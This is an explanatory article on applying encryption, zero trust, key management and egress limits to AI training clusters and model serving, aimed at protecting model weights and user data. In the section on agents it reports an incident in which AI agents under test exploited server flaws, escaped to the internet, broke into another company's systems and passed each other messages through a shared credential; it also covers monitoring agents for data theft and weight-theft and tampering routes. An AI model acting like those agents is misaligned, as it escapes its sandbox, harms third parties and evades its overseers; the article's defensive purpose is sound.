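# End-to-end encryption and zero trust for AI training and deployment

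## What do end-to-end encryption and zero trust mean for an AI system?

End-to-end encryption and zero trust are two approaches to computer security that AI developers use to protect their models and their users' data. In end-to-end encryption, only the intended endpoints of an exchange hold the keys, so the machines between them cannot read the data they handle. A zero trust network checks who is making each request and what they are asking for, even when the request comes from inside the network. Both approaches predate large language models. Messaging apps such as Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage made end-to-end encryption common, while zero trust developed in corporate and government networks.

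End-to-end encryption and zero trust both need some adjustment before they fit an AI system. A messaging service can deliver messages without reading them, but a chatbot company has to compute on what its users type. The model it uses to do this was expensive to train and is stored in files that somebody could copy.

### What there is to steal

A company building a chatbot first gathers text, such as books, websites, code and recorded conversations. Some of it is scraped from the open web and some of it is private. The company then trains the model on this text. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, computers work through a very large general dataset and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment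 on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A commercial assistant has billions or trillions of weights, and training can take months. Machines fail during a run that long, so the company regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the training state from which it can resume.

After training, the company deploys the model to answer users' requests. Inference is the process of using the model's weights to compute an output from a user's prompt. The company may log these exchanges and use them for the next round of fine-tuning, so a private conversation can become training data.

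A thief could steal something valuable at any of these points. Raw training data and fine-tuning data may both contain medical records or company documents, and the fine-tuning data is often more sensitive. A checkpoint saved late in training is nearly the finished model. Prompts and outputs accumulate into something like a search history, which can reveal a person's health, family or religion. Credentials, such as passwords, access tokens and encryption keys, are worth little in themselves but can give a thief access to everything else.

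The weights are usually the most valuable thing a thief could steal from a developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense, along with the data gathering and research behind the model. To run the model, the thief then needs only the architecture and computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the arrangement of mathematical operations in which the weights are used, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights themselves. The thief can then use the model without the developer's usage limits or monitoring.

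The size of a leading model's weights helps the defender somewhat, because moving terabytes out of a building is slow and fairly conspicuous. But an engineer can carry out in his head an architecture or the tricks and findings that make training work, and encrypting files does very little to stop him from sharing them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes these tricks and findings as scattered across source code, documents, messages and human expertise, and notes that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on.

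A working product can't keep its model weights offline. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reports OpenAI's position that models have to be accessible online to be useful, and that this exposes them to attack.

### Who distrusts whom

Inference usually involves a model owner, a data owner and an operator, who runs the machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes what the two owners want to hide. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret. The data owner, who may be a person with a phone or a hospital with patient files, wants to keep prompts and outputs secret.

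One company can hold two of these roles, as when a developer serves its own model from its own data centre, or three separate parties can hold them. In 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of its models would run on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) in Google's cloud servers to answer requests from Apple devices. In that arrangement, Apple owns the model, Google operates the machines and the device's user owns the data.

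A model owner in that position has to worry that someone on the operator's staff will copy the weights, especially when the model runs on a customer's premises. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the company's system, lists more ordinary risks to the data owner. A software update may start logging requests that the old version discarded. An administrator fixing an outage may copy live data in the process, and criminals target administrators' credentials because those accounts have such broad access. The user cannot check any of this from outside.

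Operators have their own reasons to want less access. An operator that cannot read its customers' data cannot leak it, and has little to hand over if a government asks. Even a model's owner may want to limit its own access. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider isolating the weights from the start of pretraining, so that the company that made them has no direct access.

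*Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a proposal for adapting zero trust to machine learning, describes four broad kinds of attacker. Outsiders, including criminals, steal passwords or exploit an exposed service. Insiders already have legitimate access and know where things are. A compromised supplier can deliver the attack inside a software library, hardware or a ready-made model. Hugging Face, a site for sharing such models, hosted more than a million of them by September 2024. States have the most money and patience, and can stay inside a network for years.

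RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. One uses a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a device. RAND also grades defences from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop. The experts it interviewed differed widely over what the most capable states can do, but generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger. Insiders are also the hardest attackers for encryption and access control to stop.

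### What encryption can hide

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into scrambled data, the ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can turn back. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It is fast, which suits bulk data such as a checkpoint of several terabytes, but the two sides first need a safe way to share the key. Public-key encryption solves that problem with a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Public-key encryption is slow, so practical systems combine the two methods. They encrypt the data with a fresh symmetric key, then encrypt that short key with the recipient's public key.

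With end-to-end encryption, someone who has the ciphertext but not the key should learn nothing about the content except its length. According to Knodel and colleagues, they should not be able to learn even the first letter of a message or whether it contains a given word. This protection depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice, on correct software, and on users keeping their keys secret.

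Whether an AI company can use that promise depends on the state of the data. The company can encrypt the disk that holds data at rest and the link that carries data in transit. Data in use are those a processor is computing on, and if they are protected by ordinary encryption, they have to be decrypted first.

The processor needs readable numbers because a neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, billions of times over. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.2 and 0.7, one step gives 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. If those four numbers are encrypted in the usual way, the processor holds four strings that look random, and their products and sums have no useful relation to 1.3. Training also needs readable numbers every time it adjusts the weights. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that these were not yet mature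 enough for inference at the scale and speed a commercial service requires.

Messaging avoids this difficulty because the platform has almost nothing to compute. The sender's phone encrypts a message, the platform passes the ciphertext along, and the recipient's phone decrypts it. Both endpoints are devices held by the people talking. Hackers who break into the platform, or employees who try to read the messages there, find ciphertext. Even small conveniences make this design harder to maintain. For example, when an app fetches a link preview, a third party may have to process part of the message.

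When a user talks to a cloud model, one of the endpoints is a server. Apple said in 2024 that the server hardware needs unencrypted access to the request, which "precludes the use of end-to-end encryption" in its full form. A chatbot's website encrypts the connection from the browser, but that encryption may end at a machine that distributes requests among the operator's servers and could log every one of them. A provider can therefore truthfully say that it encrypts data in transit and at rest even though its staff can read all of it.

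One solution is to make the endpoint a protected part of the server instead of the whole server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the operating system and administrators should be unable to read. A program inside the TEE decrypts incoming data, computes on them, and encrypts the result before sending it out. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what software the TEE has loaded. A user's device can check this statement before sending any data, and send nothing if the TEE has loaded unexpected software. Confidential computing is the name for this way of protecting data in use, and some recent GPUs support it.

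Apple's post calls complete end-to-end encryption "not an option" but also claims end-to-end encryption from the user's device to its approved servers. The second claim is defensible if the user intends that server, running that software, to read the request. But Knodel and colleagues rightly object to treating a TEE's protection as interchangeable with end-to-end encryption. A messaging app's secrecy depends on mathematics and the two phones, while a TEE's depends on the chip's design, manufacturer and supply chain, and researchers have repeatedly found practical attacks on such hardware. Anyone offered "end-to-end encrypted AI" therefore has reason to ask where their request is decrypted and who built the system that decrypts it.

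### Who may reach the data

Zero trust addresses a different problem, which is how to decide who gets access to the data. The older approach guards a perimeter. A firewall surrounds the internal network, and once users identify themselves, they can reach a broad range of machines inside it. An attacker who gets in, perhaps with a single stolen password, can also move from machine to machine, which security engineers call lateral movement.

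The Jericho Forum popularised the case against relying on perimeters in 2004, and John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust". The standard reference is Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), titled *Zero Trust Architecture*. They define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions on each request, granting the least privilege the task requires, on a network one must regard as already compromised. Seven tenets follow, in paraphrase:

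1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network.
3. Access to a resource lasts for one session, and access to one resource does not bring access to another.
4. The rules take account of who or what is asking, the state of the device and the circumstances, such as the time of day or unusual behaviour.
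5. The organisation monitors the security of every device it owns or admits, and trusts none of them by default.
6. Authentication (establishing identity) and authorisation (establishing permission) come before access, and may recur during it.
7. The organisation gathers what it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses this to improve its rules.

These rules apply to programs as much as to people. For example, an automated job might request read access to a checkpoint in order to test the model. The request goes to a policy enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the storage system, which passes it to the policy decision point. The policy decision point has two parts, a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine grants or refuses access based on the organisation's rules and reports about the job, its machine and any current threats. The administrator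 then either issues a credential for the session and has the gateway open a connection, or has the gateway keep the connection closed. The gateway monitors any open connection and eventually closes it.

Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain how zero trust differs from perimeter security. Passengers go through one security checkpoint and can then mix freely at the boarding gates, where everyone is treated as trusted. Zero trust tries to shrink that trusted area by moving the checks as close as possible to each thing worth protecting. It also makes the access decision point a tempting target, because an attacker who controls the policy administrator can grant access at will.

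The 2020 document was not written with AI in mind, and *Zero Trust for AI Systems* criticizes it for never mentioning model files or the origin of training data. This omission matters less for theft, because a file of weights is a resource like any other. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) also said that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for other software. The omission matters more for tampering, because checking who may open a dataset does not reveal whether someone has poisoned its contents.

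A more awkward limit for a chatbot company is that Rose and colleagues apply the tenets to an organisation's own work and its work with partners, but not to anonymous members of the public, on whom a company cannot impose its internal rules. Zero trust can therefore govern the engineers and programs behind a chatbot far more tightly than its public users. Adopting the principles also does not guarantee a finished system. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that 17 of 22 federal agencies had not fully addressed federal guidance in their zero trust plans as of August 2026, six years after NIST published its document.

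Zero trust limits who can reach the data, and encryption limits what they can read if they reach it. If an intruder on a hijacked office laptop requests the checkpoint, the gateway blocks the request. A burglar who steals the disk gets ciphertext but no key. Neither defence controls what an authorised party does with the data. Rose and colleagues concede that a malicious employee in human resources may still be able to open the employee database, since their account is meant to have that access. Similarly, Knodel and colleagues point out that no technical measure can let a friend read a message and also stop them from showing it to someone else.

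## How is zero trust applied to a training cluster?

A training cluster is a group of servers, often thousands, whose GPUs work together on one model. Researchers start jobs on it, engineers replace failed machines, and automated programs copy datasets in and checkpoints out. Under zero trust, these people and programs must each pass a separate check for every resource they use.

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a model on a collection of medical conversations. Companies use different products and seldom publish the details, so this section follows the job through a typical design and notes what OpenAI and Anthropic have said about their own systems.

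### From login to a running job

The researcher first logs in through an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are. It checks a password and a physical security key. It also uses reports from management software on the laptop to check whether the company issued the machine, whether its disk is encrypted and whether it has the latest security updates. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), an account of the company's research supercomputers, names Microsoft's Entra ID as the identity provider. Entra ID can detect unusual logins and require extra verification when a session looks risky.

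Logging in only lets the researcher request a job; it doesn't give access to any dataset. OpenAI handled these requests with Kubernetes, a widely used system that assigns programs to machines. Each request lists the code, the dataset, the starting model and the number of GPUs. Kubernetes checks whether the researcher's role allows jobs in that project. A second component, the admission controller, then examines the contents of the request. It might reject a program that would have administrator rights over the server or unrestricted network access.

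The admission controller can also require signed code. To sign a program, the company's build system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and combines it with a private key to make a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the build system signed exactly that file. If the build system signs only code that somebody else has reviewed, an intruder on the researcher's laptop can't run their own program on the cluster. OpenAI required more than one person to approve changes to the code that runs its infrastructure. Requiring review is harder for experimental code, which a researcher may change twenty times a day. A company might reasonably let unreviewed experiments run if they can access only data that would do little harm if stolen.

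Once the job starts, it has to identify itself to other systems, even if the researcher has logged off. The old solution was to put a password or access key in a configuration file. These keys often last for years, and people copy them into notebooks, chat messages and code repositories. A workload identity replaces them with a short-lived credential that is issued to the running program.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. A SPIRE agent runs on each machine and first proves the machine's identity to a central SPIRE server, for example with a key stored in the machine's security chip. When the training job starts, it contacts the agent over a connection local to that machine. The agent uses the operating system to identify the calling process, and Kubernetes to identify the process's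 project and program image. If these match an entry that administrators have registered, the job receives a certificate with its name, typically valid for about an hour. The agent renews the certificate while the job runs.

The job needs no starting password, because the agent identifies it by inspecting it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer equivalents in which the cloud platform confirms the program's identity. The rest of the design largely depends on this kind of identification, since a policy can't apply to a program that nobody can identify. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* lists the lack of an identity for running AI programs among the reasons that older security designs fail.

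### Data in, checkpoints out

The job now needs the medical conversations. It presents its certificate to the storage system's access service, which checks that the job may read this dataset and issues a read-only credential for that dataset alone that expires after perhaps an hour. Someone who steals the credential can read only those conversations, and only until it expires.

Access checks can miss tampering, so *Zero Trust for AI Systems* recommends recording where each dataset came from and hashing it when it enters the company's systems. Before training, the job can recompute the hash and stop if it has changed. This would detect changes to the stored files, but not conversations that someone poisoned before the company collected them. A fairly small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

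The job needs a different permission to write its periodic checkpoints. This permission lets it add files to its own folder and read them back after a crash, but not overwrite earlier checkpoints or open another team's. The storage system encrypts the files with a key from a key management service. The job signs each checkpoint so anyone who finds the file later can tell which job produced it.

Most checkpoints are used only for recovery. If the researcher wants to release this one, it has to go into the model registry, the catalogue from which serving systems load their models. The registry checks the job's signature and the record of which code and dataset went into the model. It may also require test results and approval from someone other than the researcher. If the model meets these requirements, the registry adds its own signature, and serving systems refuse to load any model without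 it.

The registry should also check the file's format. Some older model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens the file, so a model from a stranger may be malware. Newer formats avoid this by holding only numbers and labels.

### Who may touch the weights

The job in this example reads the weights as part of its ordinary work. A person who wants to read or copy them directly presents a greater risk, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they require two or more people to approve such access. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published in May 2025, lists two-party authorisation among more than 100 security controls. Another is binary allowlisting, which allows only approved programs to run on employees' computers.

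OpenAI says its employees request access to resources through AccessManager, a service it built. A written policy for each resource determines who has to approve a request, and storage that contains model weights requires more than one approver. Approvals expire after a set time. People who can't find a narrow role tend to ask for a broad one, so OpenAI also had GPT-4 suggest which role would give an employee the access they needed, and humans checked the suggestions.

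Expiry reduces the number of accounts worth stealing at any one time. Suppose 500 researchers each need direct access to the weights for one day a month. If their access is permanent, an attacker can choose among 500 accounts on any day. If they get one-day approvals spread evenly over 21 working days, about 24 accounts have access at a time. An attacker who steals one of the other 476 has to request access and get a colleague of the victim to approve it.

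The colleague may well approve an attacker's request. People who receive many requests stop reading them, and a message saying "need this for the eval, can you approve?" looks much the same whether an attacker or a coworker sends it. Two-person approval is stronger when the approver knows the work and gets few requests. It also needs to cover changes to the approval policy itself, since otherwise one administrator can switch it off.

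Research makes narrow access difficult to maintain. Researchers studying how a model works internally have to read its weights, and those investigating a failed training run may not know in advance which logs, datasets or checkpoints will matter. If each request takes a day, they will ask for everything at once and keep renewing their access. OpenAI accepted in 2024 that research sometimes needs exceptions, with other controls to compensate. Fewer exceptions are needed if researchers can run their analysis inside the cluster and take out only the results. For example, they can chart what the weights do without copying them, and the chart is only a few megabytes.

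### Agents with their own logins

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software, now do some of the researcher's work. An agent might prepare the dataset, submit the job and restart it overnight. The simplest way to set this up is to let the agent use the researcher's login, but that gives it all of the researcher's access, including access unrelated to the task. The logs then don't show whether the agent or the researcher took an action.

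A zero trust design gives the agent its own identity. For this task, the agent might be able to read the medical dataset and submit jobs to one project, but not approve requests or promote a model to the registry. Its credential can also record which person it is working for, so that it never gets access that person lacks. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* proposes a credential for this purpose called an "Agent Delegation Token".

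An incident at OpenAI shows the risk of sharing credentials between jobs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exploited flaws in an internal server, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The server supplied software packages, and many jobs used the same credential to reach it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in separate tests had been using that credential to leave each other messages on the server, without having to exploit any flaw. If each job had had its own identity and each identity a private area on the server, the agents would have needed to find a flaw to exchange messages.

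An agent can also misuse its legitimate access, so OpenAI monitors its agents' actions as well as their access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine a model's internal activity, actions and available reasoning, and alert staff to suspected data theft or unauthorised access. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers.

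### Small zones and the paths between them

Besides checking who may use a service, the company limits which machines can send it traffic, a practice called microsegmentation. It divides its network into small zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule allows it. The fine-tuning job might have three rules, which let it contact the dataset store, the checkpoint store and the server that renews its certificate. If an intruder takes over the job and tries to connect to the payroll system or another team's servers, the network drops the connection before the target system checks a password.

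The programs that prepare training data need an especially small zone because they constantly open files from untrusted sources. The security company Rapid7 advises keeping these programs away from credentials that control the whole cluster. It also suggests treating it as a warning sign if one of them reads stored passwords or contacts internal services it has no reason to use.

According to OpenAI's 2024 account, its research environment blocked all outbound network connections except those to listed destinations. Private links to cloud services kept the list short. Some riskier tasks ran in gVisor, a layer of software that separates a program from the server's operating system.

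Two years later, the agents reached the internet anyway. The jobs they ran in had no direct internet connection, but they could reach the package server, which could reach the internet. Each connection was there for a good reason, but together they made a route nobody had intended. An engineer who reviews the rules one at a time can easily miss such a route. It is safer to work out everything a job could reach if an attacker also controlled each service it talks to.

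OpenAI has since barred high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, whether directly or through other systems, except for a tightly controlled service that some of them need to fetch web content. These jobs run in separate virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers. There are two independent layers of network controls, one around each virtual machine and another around the cluster, so a single flaw should not be enough for a job to get out. OpenAI has also tried to prevent a hijacked job from changing its own network rules.

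OpenAI reported that the change brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In mid-August 2026, a significant number of jobs involving its upcoming Astra models were still waiting to move to the new environment. Restricting a cluster's connections after researchers have come to depend on them is probably much more disruptive than restricting them from the start.

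### How slowly must data leave?

All of these checks can fail. An egress limit is meant for when they have failed and a thief is already copying the weights. It relies on the weights being large.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

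The thief can first shrink the file by rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 bits each, which cuts each transfer time to a quarter. Engineers often do this so that a model will run on cheaper hardware, usually with a modest loss of quality.

| Total outgoing speed | 2 TB (16 bits per weight) | 0.5 TB (4 bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
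| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

Short-lived credentials are not enough on their own. At 10 gigabits per second, an attacker with a one-hour credential can copy 4.5 terabytes before it expires.

The limit has to apply to the cluster's total outbound traffic. If 100 servers each have their own allowance of 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls all of them can send 1 gigabit per second and finish in an afternoon. The limit also has to leave room for legitimate traffic, but text needs little bandwidth. At roughly 4 bytes per token, 10 megabits per second carries about 300,000 tokens per second. Moving a finished model to another data centre takes much more bandwidth, so it needs an exception with its own approval.

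In 2025, Anthropic described its egress controls as preliminary. They limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic expected eventually to set it low enough that even a thief who had seriously compromised its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before being detected. The company also found that to develop the controls it had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. OpenAI's changes after the 2026 incident include monitoring approved connections for unusual volumes of data.

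An egress limit only slows the theft of a model's weights, so the company still has to detect the leak before the thief has a full copy. OpenAI's agents began their breakout on July 8, and the company detected suspicious internal activity on July 19. The agents were looking for answers to their test, but a thief stealing weights at 10 megabits per second could have sent out about 1.2 terabytes in those eleven days, more than twice the size of the 4-bit copy in the table. A limit of 10 megabits per second therefore protects a model of this size only if the company can reliably notice a steady leak within four days.

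The method does not protect small secrets such as passwords and training recipes, and even a dataset of medical conversations may be only a few gigabytes. It also does not stop a thief who carries out a disk, because that data never crosses the network.

### The network between the GPUs

The fine-tuning job may run on hundreds of GPUs, which have to exchange results constantly because each one processes different examples or holds a different part of the model. Ordinary networking is too slow for this, since the operating system on each server handles every message. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one server's network card read or write another server's memory without involving the other server's operating system. InfiniBand is a type of network designed for RDMA, which also has a version for ordinary Ethernet networks. Engineers call the network that connects the GPUs the fabric.

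A small RDMA message takes a few microseconds, while asking a policy service elsewhere in the cluster for permission might take a millisecond. If one training step involves 1,000 exchanges in a row at 3 microseconds each, they take 3 milliseconds in total. Checking each one separately would raise that to about a second. The delay would recur over many thousands of steps, leaving hundreds of expensive GPUs idle each time.

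RDMA traffic also bypasses the server's operating system, where microsegmentation software often runs its checks. As a result, the fabric usually stays one trusted zone, which is the arrangement zero trust was meant to eliminate.

Some coarser protections remain. An operator can give each job its own partition of an InfiniBand network, so that its servers can't contact machines outside the partition. A server also has to supply a numerical key before it can use another server's memory, but the key normally travels unencrypted, so anyone who can watch the traffic may be able to copy it. Some newer network cards can encrypt traffic at close to full speed. This stops a wiretap, but it doesn't stop an intruder who controls one of the job's servers, because the card encrypts the intruder's messages too.

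NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a system that runs jobs in TEEs and releases the key to an encrypted model only after attestation. But the system does not cover network connections between applications, so the applications have to set up their own secure channels.

Keeping the fabric as one zone is a defensible compromise if the zone contains a single job and has strict checks at its edge. It is much harder to defend if the zone covers the whole cluster, because an intruder who gets in through a student's badly written experiment may then be able to reach the memory of the servers training the company's next model.

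### Underneath the checks

The checks so far are all programs, and they depend on the machines that run them. Firmware sits below a server's operating system and is the built-in software that starts the machine and controls its parts. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, which TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) describes as a small computer with its own operating system and network address. Engineers use it to restart or repair a machine remotely, and a building with thousands of servers is hard to run without it.

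An intruder who controls the management controller gets much the same powers. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on these controllers, warns that they often run outside normal security monitoring and that a compromise can be difficult or even impossible to detect. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported in August 2026 that the security company runZero had found more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from manufacturers including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. runZero also found 86,000 controllers reachable from the internet. In September, runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed other flaws, in OpenBMC, another kind of controller software, including ways to get past the login.

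In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack on an AI model from this level. NVIDIA took part, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). 何 (2026) reported in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the researchers remotely changed the model's weights while it was running. In one test, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack could take less than a minute, and users would not have noticed it.

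Signing the model file does not prevent this, because the signature is normally checked when the model loads, and the attacker changes the copy in memory afterwards. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the result an "integrity gap" between the model the company loaded and the one producing answers. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, explains that an attacker may be able to make the change through firmware, management controllers or other devices. The server's operating system and drivers are the easiest target.

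The demonstration is less alarming than some headlines suggest, because the attacker needs a highly privileged position on the server and could do plenty of other damage from there. Eclypsium also sells protection against this kind of attack. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. But two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium says the problem is not specific to NVIDIA's equipment. The protections NVIDIA cites also help only operators who have them and have turned them on.

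Eclypsium's examples involved a model answering questions, but the same weakness could be worse during training. If an attacker changes the weights during the fine-tuning job, the job will save the altered weights in its next checkpoint and sign them. The registry will find a valid signature from the right job, with the right code and dataset. The company could repeat part of the training on other machines and compare the results, but this takes a lot of GPU time. Large training runs also rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice, so a small, deliberate change could be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

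## Who holds the keys to training data and weights?

A fine-tuning job's dataset and checkpoints may stay in storage for months after the job ends, and copies end up in backups and other data centres. Once the company has encrypted these files, their safety depends mostly on where the keys are and who can use them.

### Encrypting a two-terabyte file

The usual choice for stored data is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a symmetric cipher that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. Longer data need a mode of operation, a rule for applying the cipher to many blocks. One of the most widely used is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which NIST standardised in Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007).

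GCM uses AES to encrypt a series of counter values, producing a stream of random-looking bits. It then flips each plaintext bit that lines up with a 1 in the stream, and flipping the same bits again recovers the plaintext. Every message encrypted with the same key needs a different nonce, a number that sets where the counter starts.

GCM also computes a tag, a checksum that nobody can forge without the key. This makes it authenticated encryption, which hides the content and detects tampering. Without the tag, an attacker could damage a model without reading it, because flipping one bit of an encrypted checkpoint flips the same bit of a weight after decryption.

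The standard limits a message to 2^39 − 256 bits, just under 64 GiB (a GiB is 2^30 bytes), because the counter has only 32 bits and would otherwise repeat. A 2 TB file of weights therefore needs at least 30 pieces. Engineers usually choose much smaller pieces, because a program shouldn't use any part of a message until it has checked the tag, and a server that holds only a share of the model needs to fetch only that share. At 4 MiB (4 × 2^20 bytes) each, the file has about 477,000 pieces, and their nonces and tags add only about 13 megabytes.

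Even if each piece has its own tag, an attacker could swap two valid pieces or replace one with its counterpart from last week's checkpoint. A GCM tag can also cover unencrypted data, so the program includes the checkpoint's name and the piece's number. A piece that has been moved or taken from another checkpoint then fails the check.

The second limit concerns nonces. The simplest way to choose one is to pick 96 random bits. With this method, NIST allows at most 2^32 messages (about 4.3 billion) per key, at which point the chance that any two nonces match is only about one in 8.6 billion. The limit is this low because a repeat, Dworkin warns, may destroy GCM's security "almost entirely". Two messages with the same nonce get the same stream, and anyone who has both ciphertexts can combine them to cancel it out. With two successive checkpoints, the result would show exactly which bits of the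 weights had changed. A repeat can also let an attacker forge tags.

Smaller pieces use up a key's allowance faster:

| Size of each piece | Pieces in a 2 TB file | Complete saves per key | Time at one save an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GiB | 30 | 143 million | 16,000 years |
| 4 MiB | 477,000 | 9,000 | 1 year |
| 64 KiB | 30.5 million | 140 | 6 days |

A company could avoid the limit by numbering its nonces instead of picking them at random. But a training job that crashes and resumes from a checkpoint might resume an old count and reuse nonces. Using a new key for each checkpoint is safer and keeps every key thousands of times below the limit. Participants at two NIST workshops called the limit a significant problem, and one proposed solution is a version of GCM with blocks and nonces twice as long.

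### A key for every file

A new key for each checkpoint soon means thousands of keys, and somebody has to store those safely too. Envelope encryption solves this by encrypting each file's key with a second key, which stays in the key management service (KMS). It usually works like this:

1. The training job asks the KMS for a data key. The KMS generates 32 random bytes and returns them in two forms, one readable and one wrapped, meaning encrypted with the second key.
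2. The job encrypts the checkpoint with the readable data key and then erases that key from memory.
3. The job stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted checkpoint.
4. A program that wants to load the checkpoint sends the wrapped key to the KMS. If the policy allows it, the KMS unwraps the data key, logs the request and returns the key.

The KMS handles only 32 bytes at a time, however large the file, which also makes the second key easy to replace. A company with 10,000 checkpoints of 2 TB each has to rewrap 320 kilobytes of data keys instead of re-encrypting 20 petabytes of weights. If a hospital withdraws its patients' conversations, the company can destroy the second key to make every copy unreadable, including backups it has forgotten about. But anything a model has already learned from the conversations stays in its weights.

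Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it acceptable to keep encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, with weaker protection than the machines that decrypt them, because the ciphertext is useless without the key. They also point out that a good KMS never reveals the second key, so a thief needs permission to use the key rather than a copy of it.

### Where to keep the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the KMS when a model runs in a TEE on a cloud provider's machines. The most convenient option is to use the provider's own KMS, in the model owner's account. Some of these services can already restrict a key to an attested TEE. But one provider then holds both the encrypted weights and the means of decrypting them, so a thief who takes over the provider or the account may get both.

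A model owner can instead run a KMS on its own machine, perhaps hosted by a different provider. Someone who controls the cloud account then can't edit the key policy. But key requests must cross an outside network, and the owner has to build a KMS that protects its keys and checks attestations correctly. Both are difficult, and a large cloud provider probably has much more practice at them than an AI company.

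The last option is to run the KMS inside the TEE that runs the model, so that the key originates there and never leaves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively make this arrangement necessary. It is awkward to operate because some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key. One workaround is to hold the key in the memory of a TEE that never shuts down, but then a power failure could destroy the only key to the stored weights.

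Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example that shows the danger of the convenient option. A thief takes over an administrator's account at Amazon Web Services, where the model owner keeps its weights. The thief finds the encrypted weights in storage and sees which KMS key protects them. The account may not have permission to decrypt with that key, but it can edit the policy that grants permission. The thief adds the account to the policy, has the KMS unwrap the data key and decrypts the weights.

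The thief edited the key policy to allow the request before making it, so the KMS released the key as designed, and the log shows an authorised user decrypting a file. AES was not broken. A rule that released the key only to an attested TEE would not have helped, because the thief could have deleted that rule in the same edit.

The company can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve any change to the key policy, or by keeping the keys in a separate account with different administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. The log has to be stored where the stolen account can't erase it, and someone has to read it before the copying finishes. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline until a server needs to load the weights. That suits a model that loads once a week, but it does much less for a popular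 service whose servers restart all day, because the KMS would hardly ever be offline.

### What encryption at rest stops

Encryption at rest works very well against a thief who has the files but can't use the KMS. A stolen disk, a lost backup tape or a discarded, unwiped drive contains only ciphertext.

Encryption is less certain to protect files in an exposed storage bucket, a cloud container that a company has opened to the public by mistake. In the simplest setup, the storage service holds the keys and decrypts files automatically for anyone with permission to download them, so a stranger who finds the open bucket gets plaintext. If downloading a readable file also requires permission from the KMS, the stranger can't read the files.

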